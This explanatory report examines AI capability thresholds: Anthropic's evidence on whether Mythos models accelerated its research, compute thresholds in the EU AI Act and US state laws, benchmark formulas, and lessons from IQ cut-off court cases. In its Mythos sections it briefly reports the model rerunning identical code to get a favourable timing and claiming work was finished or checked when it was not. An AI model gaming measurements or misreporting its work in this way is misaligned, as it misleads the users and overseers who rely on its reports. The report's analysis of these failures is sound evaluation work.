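The third reason was that overall progress rises much less than individual productivity, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as without AI. Anthropic calculated that doubling its rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

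Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the effect much closer to the threshold. The AI safety organisation's article estimates that a true fourfold acceleration of research labour would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. A simple formula shows how far apart the two estimates are. Suppose that

speed of progress = (productivity gain)^k

If doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold gain, k is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. If a fourfold gain makes progress 1.75 times as fast, k is about 0.40, and a gain of less than sixfold would double the pace. Anthropic did not publish the figure it used or how it estimated that figure.

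The Redwood article considers a true fourfold acceleration very unlikely, so it doesn't conclude that Anthropic was near the threshold. METR also suspects that staff overestimated their gains. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise thinks AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly. The conclusion drawn from the third reason is therefore probably right, but mainly because the survey figure was too high.

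Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic admits to some selection bias, because it looked into claims of large contributions but not into cases where staff might have given the model too little credit.

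### How much rested on staff judgement

Anthropic based its decision mainly on its daily experience with Mythos Preview, rather than on any of these reasons. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety policy, made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to show others the basis for this judgement, because the model did so well on any task precise enough to be a formal test.

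Anthropic published some examples of Mythos Preview's failures. While writing a technical tutorial, the model made four factual errors, which the user had to catch. In another case, it ran about 160 more experiments after finishing a performance task, mostly repeating identical code to get a favorable timing by chance. These failures are informative because they come from real work, but Anthropic selected them, and people outside the company can't tell how typical they are.

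Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of staff who thought it already could might have been anywhere from almost zero to 27%. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these counts, as they had for the previous model, but didn't hold any.

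Some evidence came from an external tester, which gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. The model found four, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the same four. But the problem was unusually easy to check, and Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly.

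Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. The published material supports the narrower claim that Mythos Preview was not yet a general replacement for a researcher. The assessment of whether AI had substantially accelerated the company's work depended on interviews and internal estimates that outsiders could not check.

### The same jump measured from outside

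Anterola and colleagues worked out their own ratio by reading scores off Anthropic's chart. Claude Opus 4.5 was at 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview at 161 in April 2026, a gain of 16 points in 134 days. For a baseline, they used Claude 3 Opus at 122 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 138, which came out 357 days apart:

recent rate = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

earlier rate = (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

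ratio = 43.6 / 16.4 ≈ 2.66

Since both gains are 16 points, the ratio is 357 divided by 134, or about 2.7. That is above Anthropic's cutoff of two and below the cutoff of five that Anterola and colleagues propose. They concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. The same figures would meet Anthropic's condition on speed if the pace continued for a year and AI were plausibly responsible.

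They skipped Claude Opus 4.6 because it came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, and their rule requires a gap of at least three months. Starting from Opus 4.6, which scored 152, gives a ratio of 3.29. A single large jump looks steeper over a shorter period, which helps explain why Anthropic's own ratios varied so much.

The result also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its public index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If Anthropic's earlier rate had been half what Anterola and colleagues assumed, the ratio would be 5.3, above their threshold.

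The scores themselves are uncertain. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by an independent statistical consultant, criticizes Anthropic for sharing its results only as a hard-to-read chart. In June, Anthropic estimated Mythos Preview's score at 158.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 156.2 to 162.8. If the other scores stayed the same, the June estimate would lower the ratio from 2.66 to 2.3, and the bottom of the interval would lower it to 1.9.

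### Why the slope is a late alarm

Suppose that in January a company starts using a model that doubles the pace of its research. The benefit appears in the index only when the next model is ready, perhaps in June. One high score could be luck, so analysts might wait for another model before calling it a trend. By then the company may have been working at the faster pace for most of a year, and its newest model may be accelerating research further.

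Dating models by their public release can add to the delay. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company published its assessment. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date models from when they become available inside a company, and warn that a developer could delay a release to avoid crossing the threshold.

They also see an advantage in measuring acceleration after it has happened. If AI has already accelerated progress fivefold, every company should be able to agree that the threshold has been met. But that delay makes the measure a poor choice for deciding when to prepare.

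Anthropic's threshold compares progress with what would have happened without significant help from AI, but the slope compares it with past progress. Suppose research is getting harder, so that without AI the company's rate would have fallen from 14 points a year to 7. If AI kept the rate at 14, the trend line would stay straight even though progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

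In an August 2026 report, Anthropic stated that internal use of AI had been a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress. A steady trend in the index is therefore weaker evidence against AI-driven acceleration than Anthropic's argument for ruling it out assumes.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Opus 4.7, the first model compared after Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the trend set by earlier models, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, according to a comment quoting Anthropic under the LessWrong version of the article by Forecasting AI Futures. The old trend was about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it. The Opus 4.7 result was only partly reassuring. Because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, its result couldn't show whether Anthropic's best models were still improving faster.

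Mythos 5 was a better test. In June 2026 it scored 161.3, 2.4 points above the new estimate for Mythos Preview. The two system cards were published 63 days apart, so this gain equals about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old rate. Anthropic interpreted this as a one-time jump in the trend line, followed by growth at the earlier rate.

That is the simplest reading, but 63 days was too short to exclude the alternative. Anthropic would have gained 2.3 points in that time at the old rate and 4.7 points at twice that rate. The confidence interval for Mythos 5 extended about 4 points in each direction. Two models tested on many of the same benchmarks can be compared more precisely than that interval suggests, but a difference of 2.4 points would still be hard to detect.

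The index was also changing underneath the scores. Anthropic recalculates the whole scale whenever it adds models and benchmarks:

| Model | April 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 161 (read off the chart) | 158.9 | |
| Mythos 5 | | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | | | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | | | 162.0 |

Comparing the headline scores in the June and September system cards gives an improvement of 0.7 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, but scoring both models on the September scale gives 2.5 points. Anthropic warns that new values don't match old ones and that the changes are well within the margins of error. These changes are still large enough to hide most of three months' progress, so a trend is only meaningful if all its scores come from the same calculation.

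In September, Anthropic again found no further acceleration and described Mythos Preview as a one-time jump. The gain since Mythos 5 was about 11 points a year, slightly below the old rate, but the interval for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.2 to 169.0, which is more than nine months of progress at the old rate.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's other evidence changed. In June it still reported the research tasks but no longer used them in its decision, and in September it didn't run them on the new model. It cited internal measures of how much AI was accelerating its research, many of which it kept secret. It did publish a more systematic review of Mythos 5's failures, based on 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. Anthropic didn't report how often human engineers do the same.

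Anthropic also built CoBench, a test based on real technical problems that its engineers had solved. The model gets the company's code, logs and messages from before the solution and has to find the cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so a lower score would rule this out. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85% and slightly below Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July. As with the index, Anthropic relied partly on staff impressions to interpret the score. It suspected that the test was misleading because its staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for such work.

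METR, an outside evaluator, tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its own hardest software tasks. It found progress roughly on trend, but couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR had scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview with an Anthropic employee and some confidential information. In one contest to train a small language model, it found an improvement consistent with faster-than-trend progress in skills relevant to AI research. It still considered the model below expert level in research judgement, and probably unable to reliably automate projects lasting several weeks.

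These findings support Anthropic's view that no model up to Mythos 5.1 could replace its researchers. They are weaker evidence about the pace of the company's research as a whole. In August, Anthropic had said it was less confident than before that the risk from automated research was low, partly because it saw early signs of possible acceleration. It also warned that very recent changes would be hard to detect with its indicators.

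In November 2026, the month it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic made the declaration Zinner describes, that the company's rate of progress had met the threshold but its newest model had not. Both can be true because a company's progress reflects the work of many people and earlier models, and the newest model has had little time to contribute. Anyone relying on the index published in September would have had little warning. It showed a jump in April, which Anthropic attributed to human research, but the line after the jump was no steeper than before.

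## How the EU AI Act and US state laws decide which models are regulated

Companies write their own capability thresholds and can reword them, as Anthropic did with CB-2. Developers must be able to tell in advance whether a law covers their models, so legislators look for a test that gives the same result whoever applies it. The EU, California and New York all chose the number of calculations it takes to train a model. The EU's law also uses benchmarks, but no benchmark score alone determines whether its strictest rules apply.

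### High-impact capabilities and the 10²⁵ presumption

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact.

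Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises whenever someone releases a more advanced model, but the training compute above which a model is presumed to meet it stays at 10²⁵ floating-point operations until the European Commission changes it. The recital calls training compute only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and says the Commission should adjust the threshold and add benchmarks.

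When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in an annex to the law, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces: the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), training data, training compute, kinds of input and output, benchmark and evaluation results, reach among businesses and number of users. The criterion on benchmarks also covers autonomy and access to tools, which the European Commission says can be decisive. The annex gives no weights or pass marks, so a high score can support a designation but can't trigger one.

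Providers can also use benchmark scores to argue against a systemic-risk classification. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), that argument can rest on the model's capabilities. The obvious evidence would be benchmark scores well below those of the best models.

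Timing makes it difficult to use benchmark scores to decide which models are regulated. Developers plan their training runs, so they usually know before training a model that it will pass a compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run. At that point, a provider can only forecast its model's benchmark scores, and such forecasts are unreliable.

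### Why legislators count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable measure for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. Erben and colleagues add that compute tracks cost, so the rules fall mainly on well-funded companies.

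A common rule of thumb shows how simple the estimate can be:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads) takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the EU's threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over the threshold. The Act also counts later training and the generation of artificial training data, so the model trained on 15 trillion tokens could still cross the threshold after its main training run.

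Nobody can calculate a benchmark score the way they can calculate training compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports using compute as the threshold "for now" because benchmarks saturate, go out of use and lack a standard procedure. A company can't plan around a legal test that may be obsolete by the time its model is ready. The submission still recommends a capability-based alternative as an option.

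The threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute works as a simple first test, rather like a score of 10 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Under the EU AI Act, though, the provider has to prove that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk.

### What a fixed number stops capturing

Researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. If, for illustration, better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. A developer that still used 10²⁵ operations would get a model as capable as one that once took 9 × 10²⁵.

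The threshold has become too high if it is meant to cover a fixed level of danger, because models as capable as those it first covered now fall below it. If it is meant to single out the most advanced models, it may have become too low, because growing budgets push many ordinary models above it.

Erben and colleagues recommend the second purpose, with a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months. The threshold hadn't changed, but passing it no longer meant that a model was among the most advanced.

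Training compute also leaves out the computation that many models now use to improve their answers by working on them for longer, because this happens when people use the model. A company could let an existing model reason ten times as long about each question, and it might solve much harder problems without any change in the training compute counted under the law. Erben and colleagues say such techniques have weakened the link between capability and compute in the main training run. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) also cites distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The Act's broad definition of training compute addresses some of this, but it doesn't cover longer reasoning during use.

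The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but by April the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

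That consolidated text includes the AI Act's first substantive amendment, which postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the amendment did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for those models since 2 August 2026, using a threshold that legislators chose in 2023. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some of them asked about model safety and independent evaluations.

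### California and New York add company size

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, with the agreed amendments |
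|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Company's yearly revenue | No test | More than $500 million for the main duties | More than $500 million |
| Can a developer argue that a model above the line is harmless? | Yes | No | No |
| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes | No | No |

The state laws don't use benchmarks to decide which models they cover. This makes them more predictable than the EU's law, but leaves no way to correct a mistake in an individual case. A very capable model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside both state laws, and officials couldn't regulate it under either one until legislators changed the definition. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

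The revenue test spares start-ups and universities the cost of compliance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that tests based on compute, revenue or spending are easier to administer and explain than tests of ability, and more predictable for companies. But revenue doesn't measure what a model can do, so two companies could release equally dangerous models and have different duties because one has higher revenue.

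To account for efficient training, the bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. A distilled model can inherit much of a larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost, so a count of only its own training operations could miss it.

### A benchmark formula for the EU

The Joint Research Centre also commissioned a study of how the EU could measure high-impact capabilities directly. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest combining several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with a reference model's score. The proposal is not the Commission's own.

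They demonstrated the method on 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH level 5 (mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A statistical technique called principal component analysis looked for the single weighted total that best captured how the models differed. It accounted for 69% of the variation and gave this formula, with each benchmark score between 0 and 1:

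score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Hobbhahn and colleagues set an example threshold of 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, scored at or above it.

Two models from 2024 show how differently this formula and the compute line can sort models. The operations below come from the rule of thumb and the developers' published figures for training data:

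| | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | About 15.6 trillion | About 18 trillion |
| Training operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (above the EU's line) | 7.8 × 10²⁴ (below it) |
| Benchmark score | 0.52 (below GPT-4o) | 1.11 (above GPT-4o) |

The larger model took nearly five times as many operations and got the lower score. The EU's presumption would cover Llama and miss Qwen, while the benchmark formula would do the reverse. (California's 10²⁶ would miss both.)

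The benchmark formula can still misclassify models near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below it, and four more correct answers out of the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have put it above. Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors to the scores and found that the ranking of the models barely changed, but a model near the threshold can cross it even when the ranking is stable. The smallest errors they tried, typically 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark, would typically move the combined score by 0.13, which would put Mistral Large above the threshold about one time in three.

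Poor testing can distort a ranking more than chance does. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st of the 33 models because it repeatedly ran out of room before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figures a proof of concept. In a legal test, the same fault would have exempted one of the more capable models on the list.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would not count as having high-impact capabilities, and its provider could stop testing. This rule-out evaluation is only reliable if the provider tries hard to get a high score, but the provider would benefit from a low one. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to limit this problem, because a poor score would look bad to customers, who see the same benchmarks. They would also ban training on the test questions and let the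 regulator's own result override the provider's if it were much better. These checks are probably weakest for tasks in which a model uses tools, because the score depends heavily on the scaffold.

To keep the threshold current, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the reference model and the instructions every six months. They would drop a benchmark once the top three models scored within one percentage point of its ceiling. By May 2025 they thought HumanEval might be saturated, and by July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. The regulator would choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds, since the formula can't determine the capability level at which models become dangerous.

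### Benchmark scores as evidence that a model is "similarly safe"

The provider of a model in the systemic-risk class can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that it meets its duties. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

The Code lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The company can then, for example, do without independent outside evaluators for the risk being compared. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks relevant to that risk. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no reason to expect new dangers from differences in design, behaviour or safeguards.

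This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests on a smaller or slightly altered model, but it depends on the benchmarks detecting any important improvement. On a 50-question test, a model with a true success rate of 70% would score no higher than a reference model with a true rate of 60% about one time in six. Using several benchmarks helps because the new model must not beat the reference on any of them. But the comparison shows very little if both models score 98%, and nothing about dangers the benchmarks don't cover.

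### What 194,955 benchmark questions cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) examined how well widely used benchmarks cover the dangers listed in the Code. These are 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking and evading human oversight, and 9 propensities (behavioural tendencies), such as discriminatory bias.

Prandi and colleagues collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand with the capabilities and propensities each one tested. Three AI models then labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels agreed most closely with the researchers' labels. Agreement beyond chance was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect. Prandi and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the whole collection.

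| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Even the large numbers overstate how much the benchmarks test these risks. Most of the questions about fabrication are ordinary factual questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, where the study counts a wrong answer as a fabrication. The study also reports that 88% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, mainly because it includes fabrication and bias in that category. Only 642 questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

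The study has serious weaknesses. Its 115,700 MMLU questions are the whole downloadable dataset, including 99,842 practice questions taken from other sources. The MMLU test itself has 14,042 questions. So about half of the questions in the study's collection are ones that developers don't normally use to report a score.

The labelling is also doubtful in places. Gemini classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which questions about mathematics or ancient languages hardly do. The check against human labels also barely tests the rarest categories. If only 17 questions in the collection concern weapons, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the check couldn't measure how well Gemini recognises them.

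The choice of benchmarks matters most. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests because they saw little direct connection with safety. Yet coding is relevant to hacking and automated AI research, and OpenAI had used SWE-bench Verified as a safety indicator. The collection also doesn't include SecureBio's biology tests, although Prandi and colleagues' own survey lists them among the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic report. A zero in the table means only that the six general benchmarks don't test an ability, and other tests for it may exist.

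Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies use more specialised, often confidential evaluations, but they are right on the narrower point that a company can't show it has assessed the Code's risks by reporting scores on popular public benchmarks. Labelling a general knowledge test more accurately would probably not make it a good test of whether a model can evade oversight. Public benchmark scores can still help show whether a model is among the most advanced, which is the Act's criterion for high-impact capabilities.

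### Lines that move with the field

Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits of "frontier AI", which they define as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum's similar definition covers a model that outperforms every other model that has been widely available for at least 12 months.

A threshold set at the best score from a year earlier updates automatically, without a delegated act. If the best model scored 146 on a capabilities index last year and the best today scores 160, any model scoring at least 146 now counts as frontier AI, and a year from now the threshold will be 160. The rule treats a model that was cheap to train the same as an expensive one with the same score.

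Under a relative definition of the frontier, a model that scores 150 is frontier AI today but won't be next year, although it will be just as able to help an attacker. Australia's census avoids this problem by keeping its 2009 cut-offs for child development. A relative definition is useful for directing scarce auditors to the newest and least understood models, but it can't show whether an older model has become safe to leave alone.

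The pace of progress also affects how many models are covered. Brundage and colleagues warn that a slowdown would leave very few. In the example, if the best model gained only 2 points in the coming year, frontier AI would include only scores from 160 to 162, and most rivals might fall short. But if the threshold then hardly moved, slower companies could catch up, and the number of frontier models would grow again.

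Developers would also find it harder to plan. They can calculate in advance how many operations a model's training will take, but whether the model will be within a year of the best depends on what their rivals release. Errors in the index add to the uncertainty. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a 3-point error changes a model's estimated lag behind the best by about 11 weeks, which could decide whether it needs an audit.

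Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that general benchmarks can also miss some dangerous models. A model trained on specialised data, such as genetic sequences, could be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on a broad set of tests. They suggest that a law could set several thresholds, one for general ability and the others for particular dangers, and apply to any model that crosses at least one.

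## Safeguards against a measure losing its meaning

Having several thresholds in a law is no better than having one if the scores behind them no longer mean what legislators assumed. Testing specialists, judges and AI researchers have worked out ways to prevent this, or at least to notice it in time. Most of these safeguards make decisions slower and less predictable, which is a drawback because a single number was attractive for its speed and predictability.

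### A fresh argument for each new use

The American professional bodies for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME) publish joint standards for testing. Under the 2014 edition, anyone who uses a test for a new purpose must justify doing so, with new evidence if the existing evidence doesn't cover it. Researchers who wanted to count depressed people with the PHQ-9, for example, should first have compared it with diagnostic interviews in the general population.

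Salaudeen and colleagues adapt this approach to AI. An evaluator starts by writing down the exact claim that a score should support, then asks how far the claim goes beyond what the benchmark tested. They list five kinds of evidence that may be needed. The table applies them to the claim that a model with a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) could help a novice make a known biological weapon:

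| Kind of validity | What an evaluator would need to know |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the steps that novices find hard, including work done by hand? |
| Criterion | Do models with higher scores help novices more in laboratory trials? |
| Construct | Do the scores reflect skill at solving laboratory problems, or partly memorised answers? |
| External | Would the model do as well if a beginner described the problem badly? |
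| Consequential | What happens when companies act on the score, for example to biologists whose requests they block? |

Most of these questions have no good answer yet. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues addresses the criterion question, but it tested only one generation of models, so it can't show whether models with higher scores give more help. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a benchmark too weak to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one, such as that a model with a very low score could not help much.

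The main drawback is the work involved, and Salaudeen and colleagues accept that nobody could build a tailored evaluation for every claim. Their case studies show how to use the method but not whether it would lead companies or regulators to make better decisions. A company that wants to release a model could also write a one-sided argument, though a written claim gives critics something specific to challenge. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the EU AI Act's use of benchmarks could create a false sense of security unless someone shows that the benchmarks capture the risk.

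### Error margins and the IQ cut-off cases

Even with a good validity argument, someone still has to decide how to treat scores just above or below a cut-off, as American courts have had to do in death-penalty cases.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, but left the states to decide how to identify them. Clinicians look for low intellectual functioning and difficulty coping with daily life, both beginning in childhood. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15, so a score of 70 is about two standard deviations below average. Florida made 70 a rigid cut-off, and its courts would not consider any other evidence of disability unless a prisoner showed a score of 70 or below.

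In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Florida's strict IQ cut-off of 70 for exempting intellectually disabled prisoners from execution was unconstitutional. Freddie Lee Hall, sentenced to death for a 1978 murder, had scored 71, though teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled. A person's score can vary with health, practice, the examiner's manner and lucky guesses, so experts read a 71 as a range from 66 to 76, with 95% confidence. The majority held that a prisoner whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present other evidence, such as a history of difficulty with everyday tasks.

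The ruling still allowed cut-offs, and Hall had not challenged states that set theirs at 75 or higher. But a score just above 70 could no longer decide a case by itself. Prisoners with such scores gained a hearing, where they still had to prove their disability.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the majority had assumed a margin of five points when the standard error of Hall's most recent test was only 2.16 points. He also argued that Florida already allowed for error by letting prisoners submit several scores, and Hall's valid scores were 71, 72, 73 and 80. Finally, he thought the ruling changed the burden of proof. States could require a prisoner to show that disability was more likely than not, but someone who scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 2 has about a 17% chance of having a true score of 70 or below.

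Another of Alito's objections was in effect about validity. Professional bodies had defined disability for other decisions, such as who should receive social services. Difficulty with daily life may matter most for those decisions, but in a murder case it matters more whether someone could understand the crime and control an impulse.

The majority had noted that combining several scores is complicated, and a later Alabama case depended on how to do it. According to SCOTUSblog, Joseph Clifton Smith's five IQ scores ranged from 72 to 78. Such scores can support opposite conclusions, depending on the method. Suppose they averaged 75 and each had a standard error of 2.5. The lowest score alone gives a range of about 67 to 77, which includes 70. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 2.5 / √5, or 1.1, and a range of about 73 to 77, which excludes 70. But averaging would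 not remove a flaw shared by all five tests.

The experts in Smith's case disagreed too. Oyez reports that Smith's side considered four of the five scores consistent with mild disability, while the state's expert placed him just above that range. Lower federal courts found Smith disabled, and Alabama appealed. On 21 May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), without deciding it. The New Republic inferred from the justices' separate opinions that the vote was five to four. KPLC's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama death penalty case* (2026) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's view that the Court was not equipped to give meaningful guidance on multiple scores. The lower court's decision stands and spares Smith from execution, but courts still have no rule for combining scores.

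AI companies could borrow the rule from *Hall* and not clear a model on its score alone when the score's margin of error includes the threshold. Anthropic's uplift of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, would then have been inconclusive, and the decision would have depended on other evidence. A company with several tests of the same ability would also need to decide in advance how to combine the results.

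A wide margin leaves many cases undecided. With METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the test would be inconclusive for any threshold between 5 and 66 hours. The margin also doesn't cover some errors, such as contamination.

### From a score to expected harm

An error margin shows how precisely a test has placed a model relative to a line, but not whether the line is in the right place. Anterola and colleagues try to base the line on harm:

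expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

One of their examples is ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals break into a network and demand payment. They estimate the extra harm if anyone could use a model like Claude Mythos Preview through a public service:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year without AI | 50,000 | Assumed, as part of a breakdown built to match a global total |
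| Extra attempts because of AI | 10%, or 5,000 | Assumed |
| Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | 0.60 | The model completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs; that real attacks succeed as often is assumed |
| Harm per successful attack | $4 million | Assumed |

The result is 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. With nine other kinds of attack, the total comes to $67.9 billion.

These figures are based on an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year worldwide. The estimate comes from published research, but its 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every result changes in proportion to it. Anterola and colleagues present nearly all the other inputs as their own provisional estimates.

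Even the measured input is uncertain. Six successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate from 26% to 88%, which would put the harm from this kind of attack between about $5 billion and $18 billion. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, which they took mostly from earlier ransomware research. The result was only 8.4%, which would reduce the harm estimate from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. They acknowledge this sevenfold difference but don't resolve it.

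The total also depends little on the test. About $50 billion of it comes from phishing, fraud and other attacks that need less skill, so by the same method a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm. Both models would far exceed $1 billion, the figure from state laws on catastrophic risk that Anterola and colleagues use for comparison. (The comparison is loose, because the laws refer to a single incident and the totals cover a year of mostly small ones.) A $1 billion threshold therefore couldn't distinguish a model that can break into a company's network on its own from one that mainly writes convincing emails.

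The estimate leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help cancelled all the harm from the less skilled attacks, about $18 billion would remain.

The calculation is more useful for showing what safeguards would have to achieve. To bring the estimated harm from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, a company would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that public access creates. Anterola and colleagues estimate that limiting access to vetted customers would reduce the harm to $0.32 billion, but this assumes that vetting works well. An auditor could test that assumption by measuring how many false identities get through.

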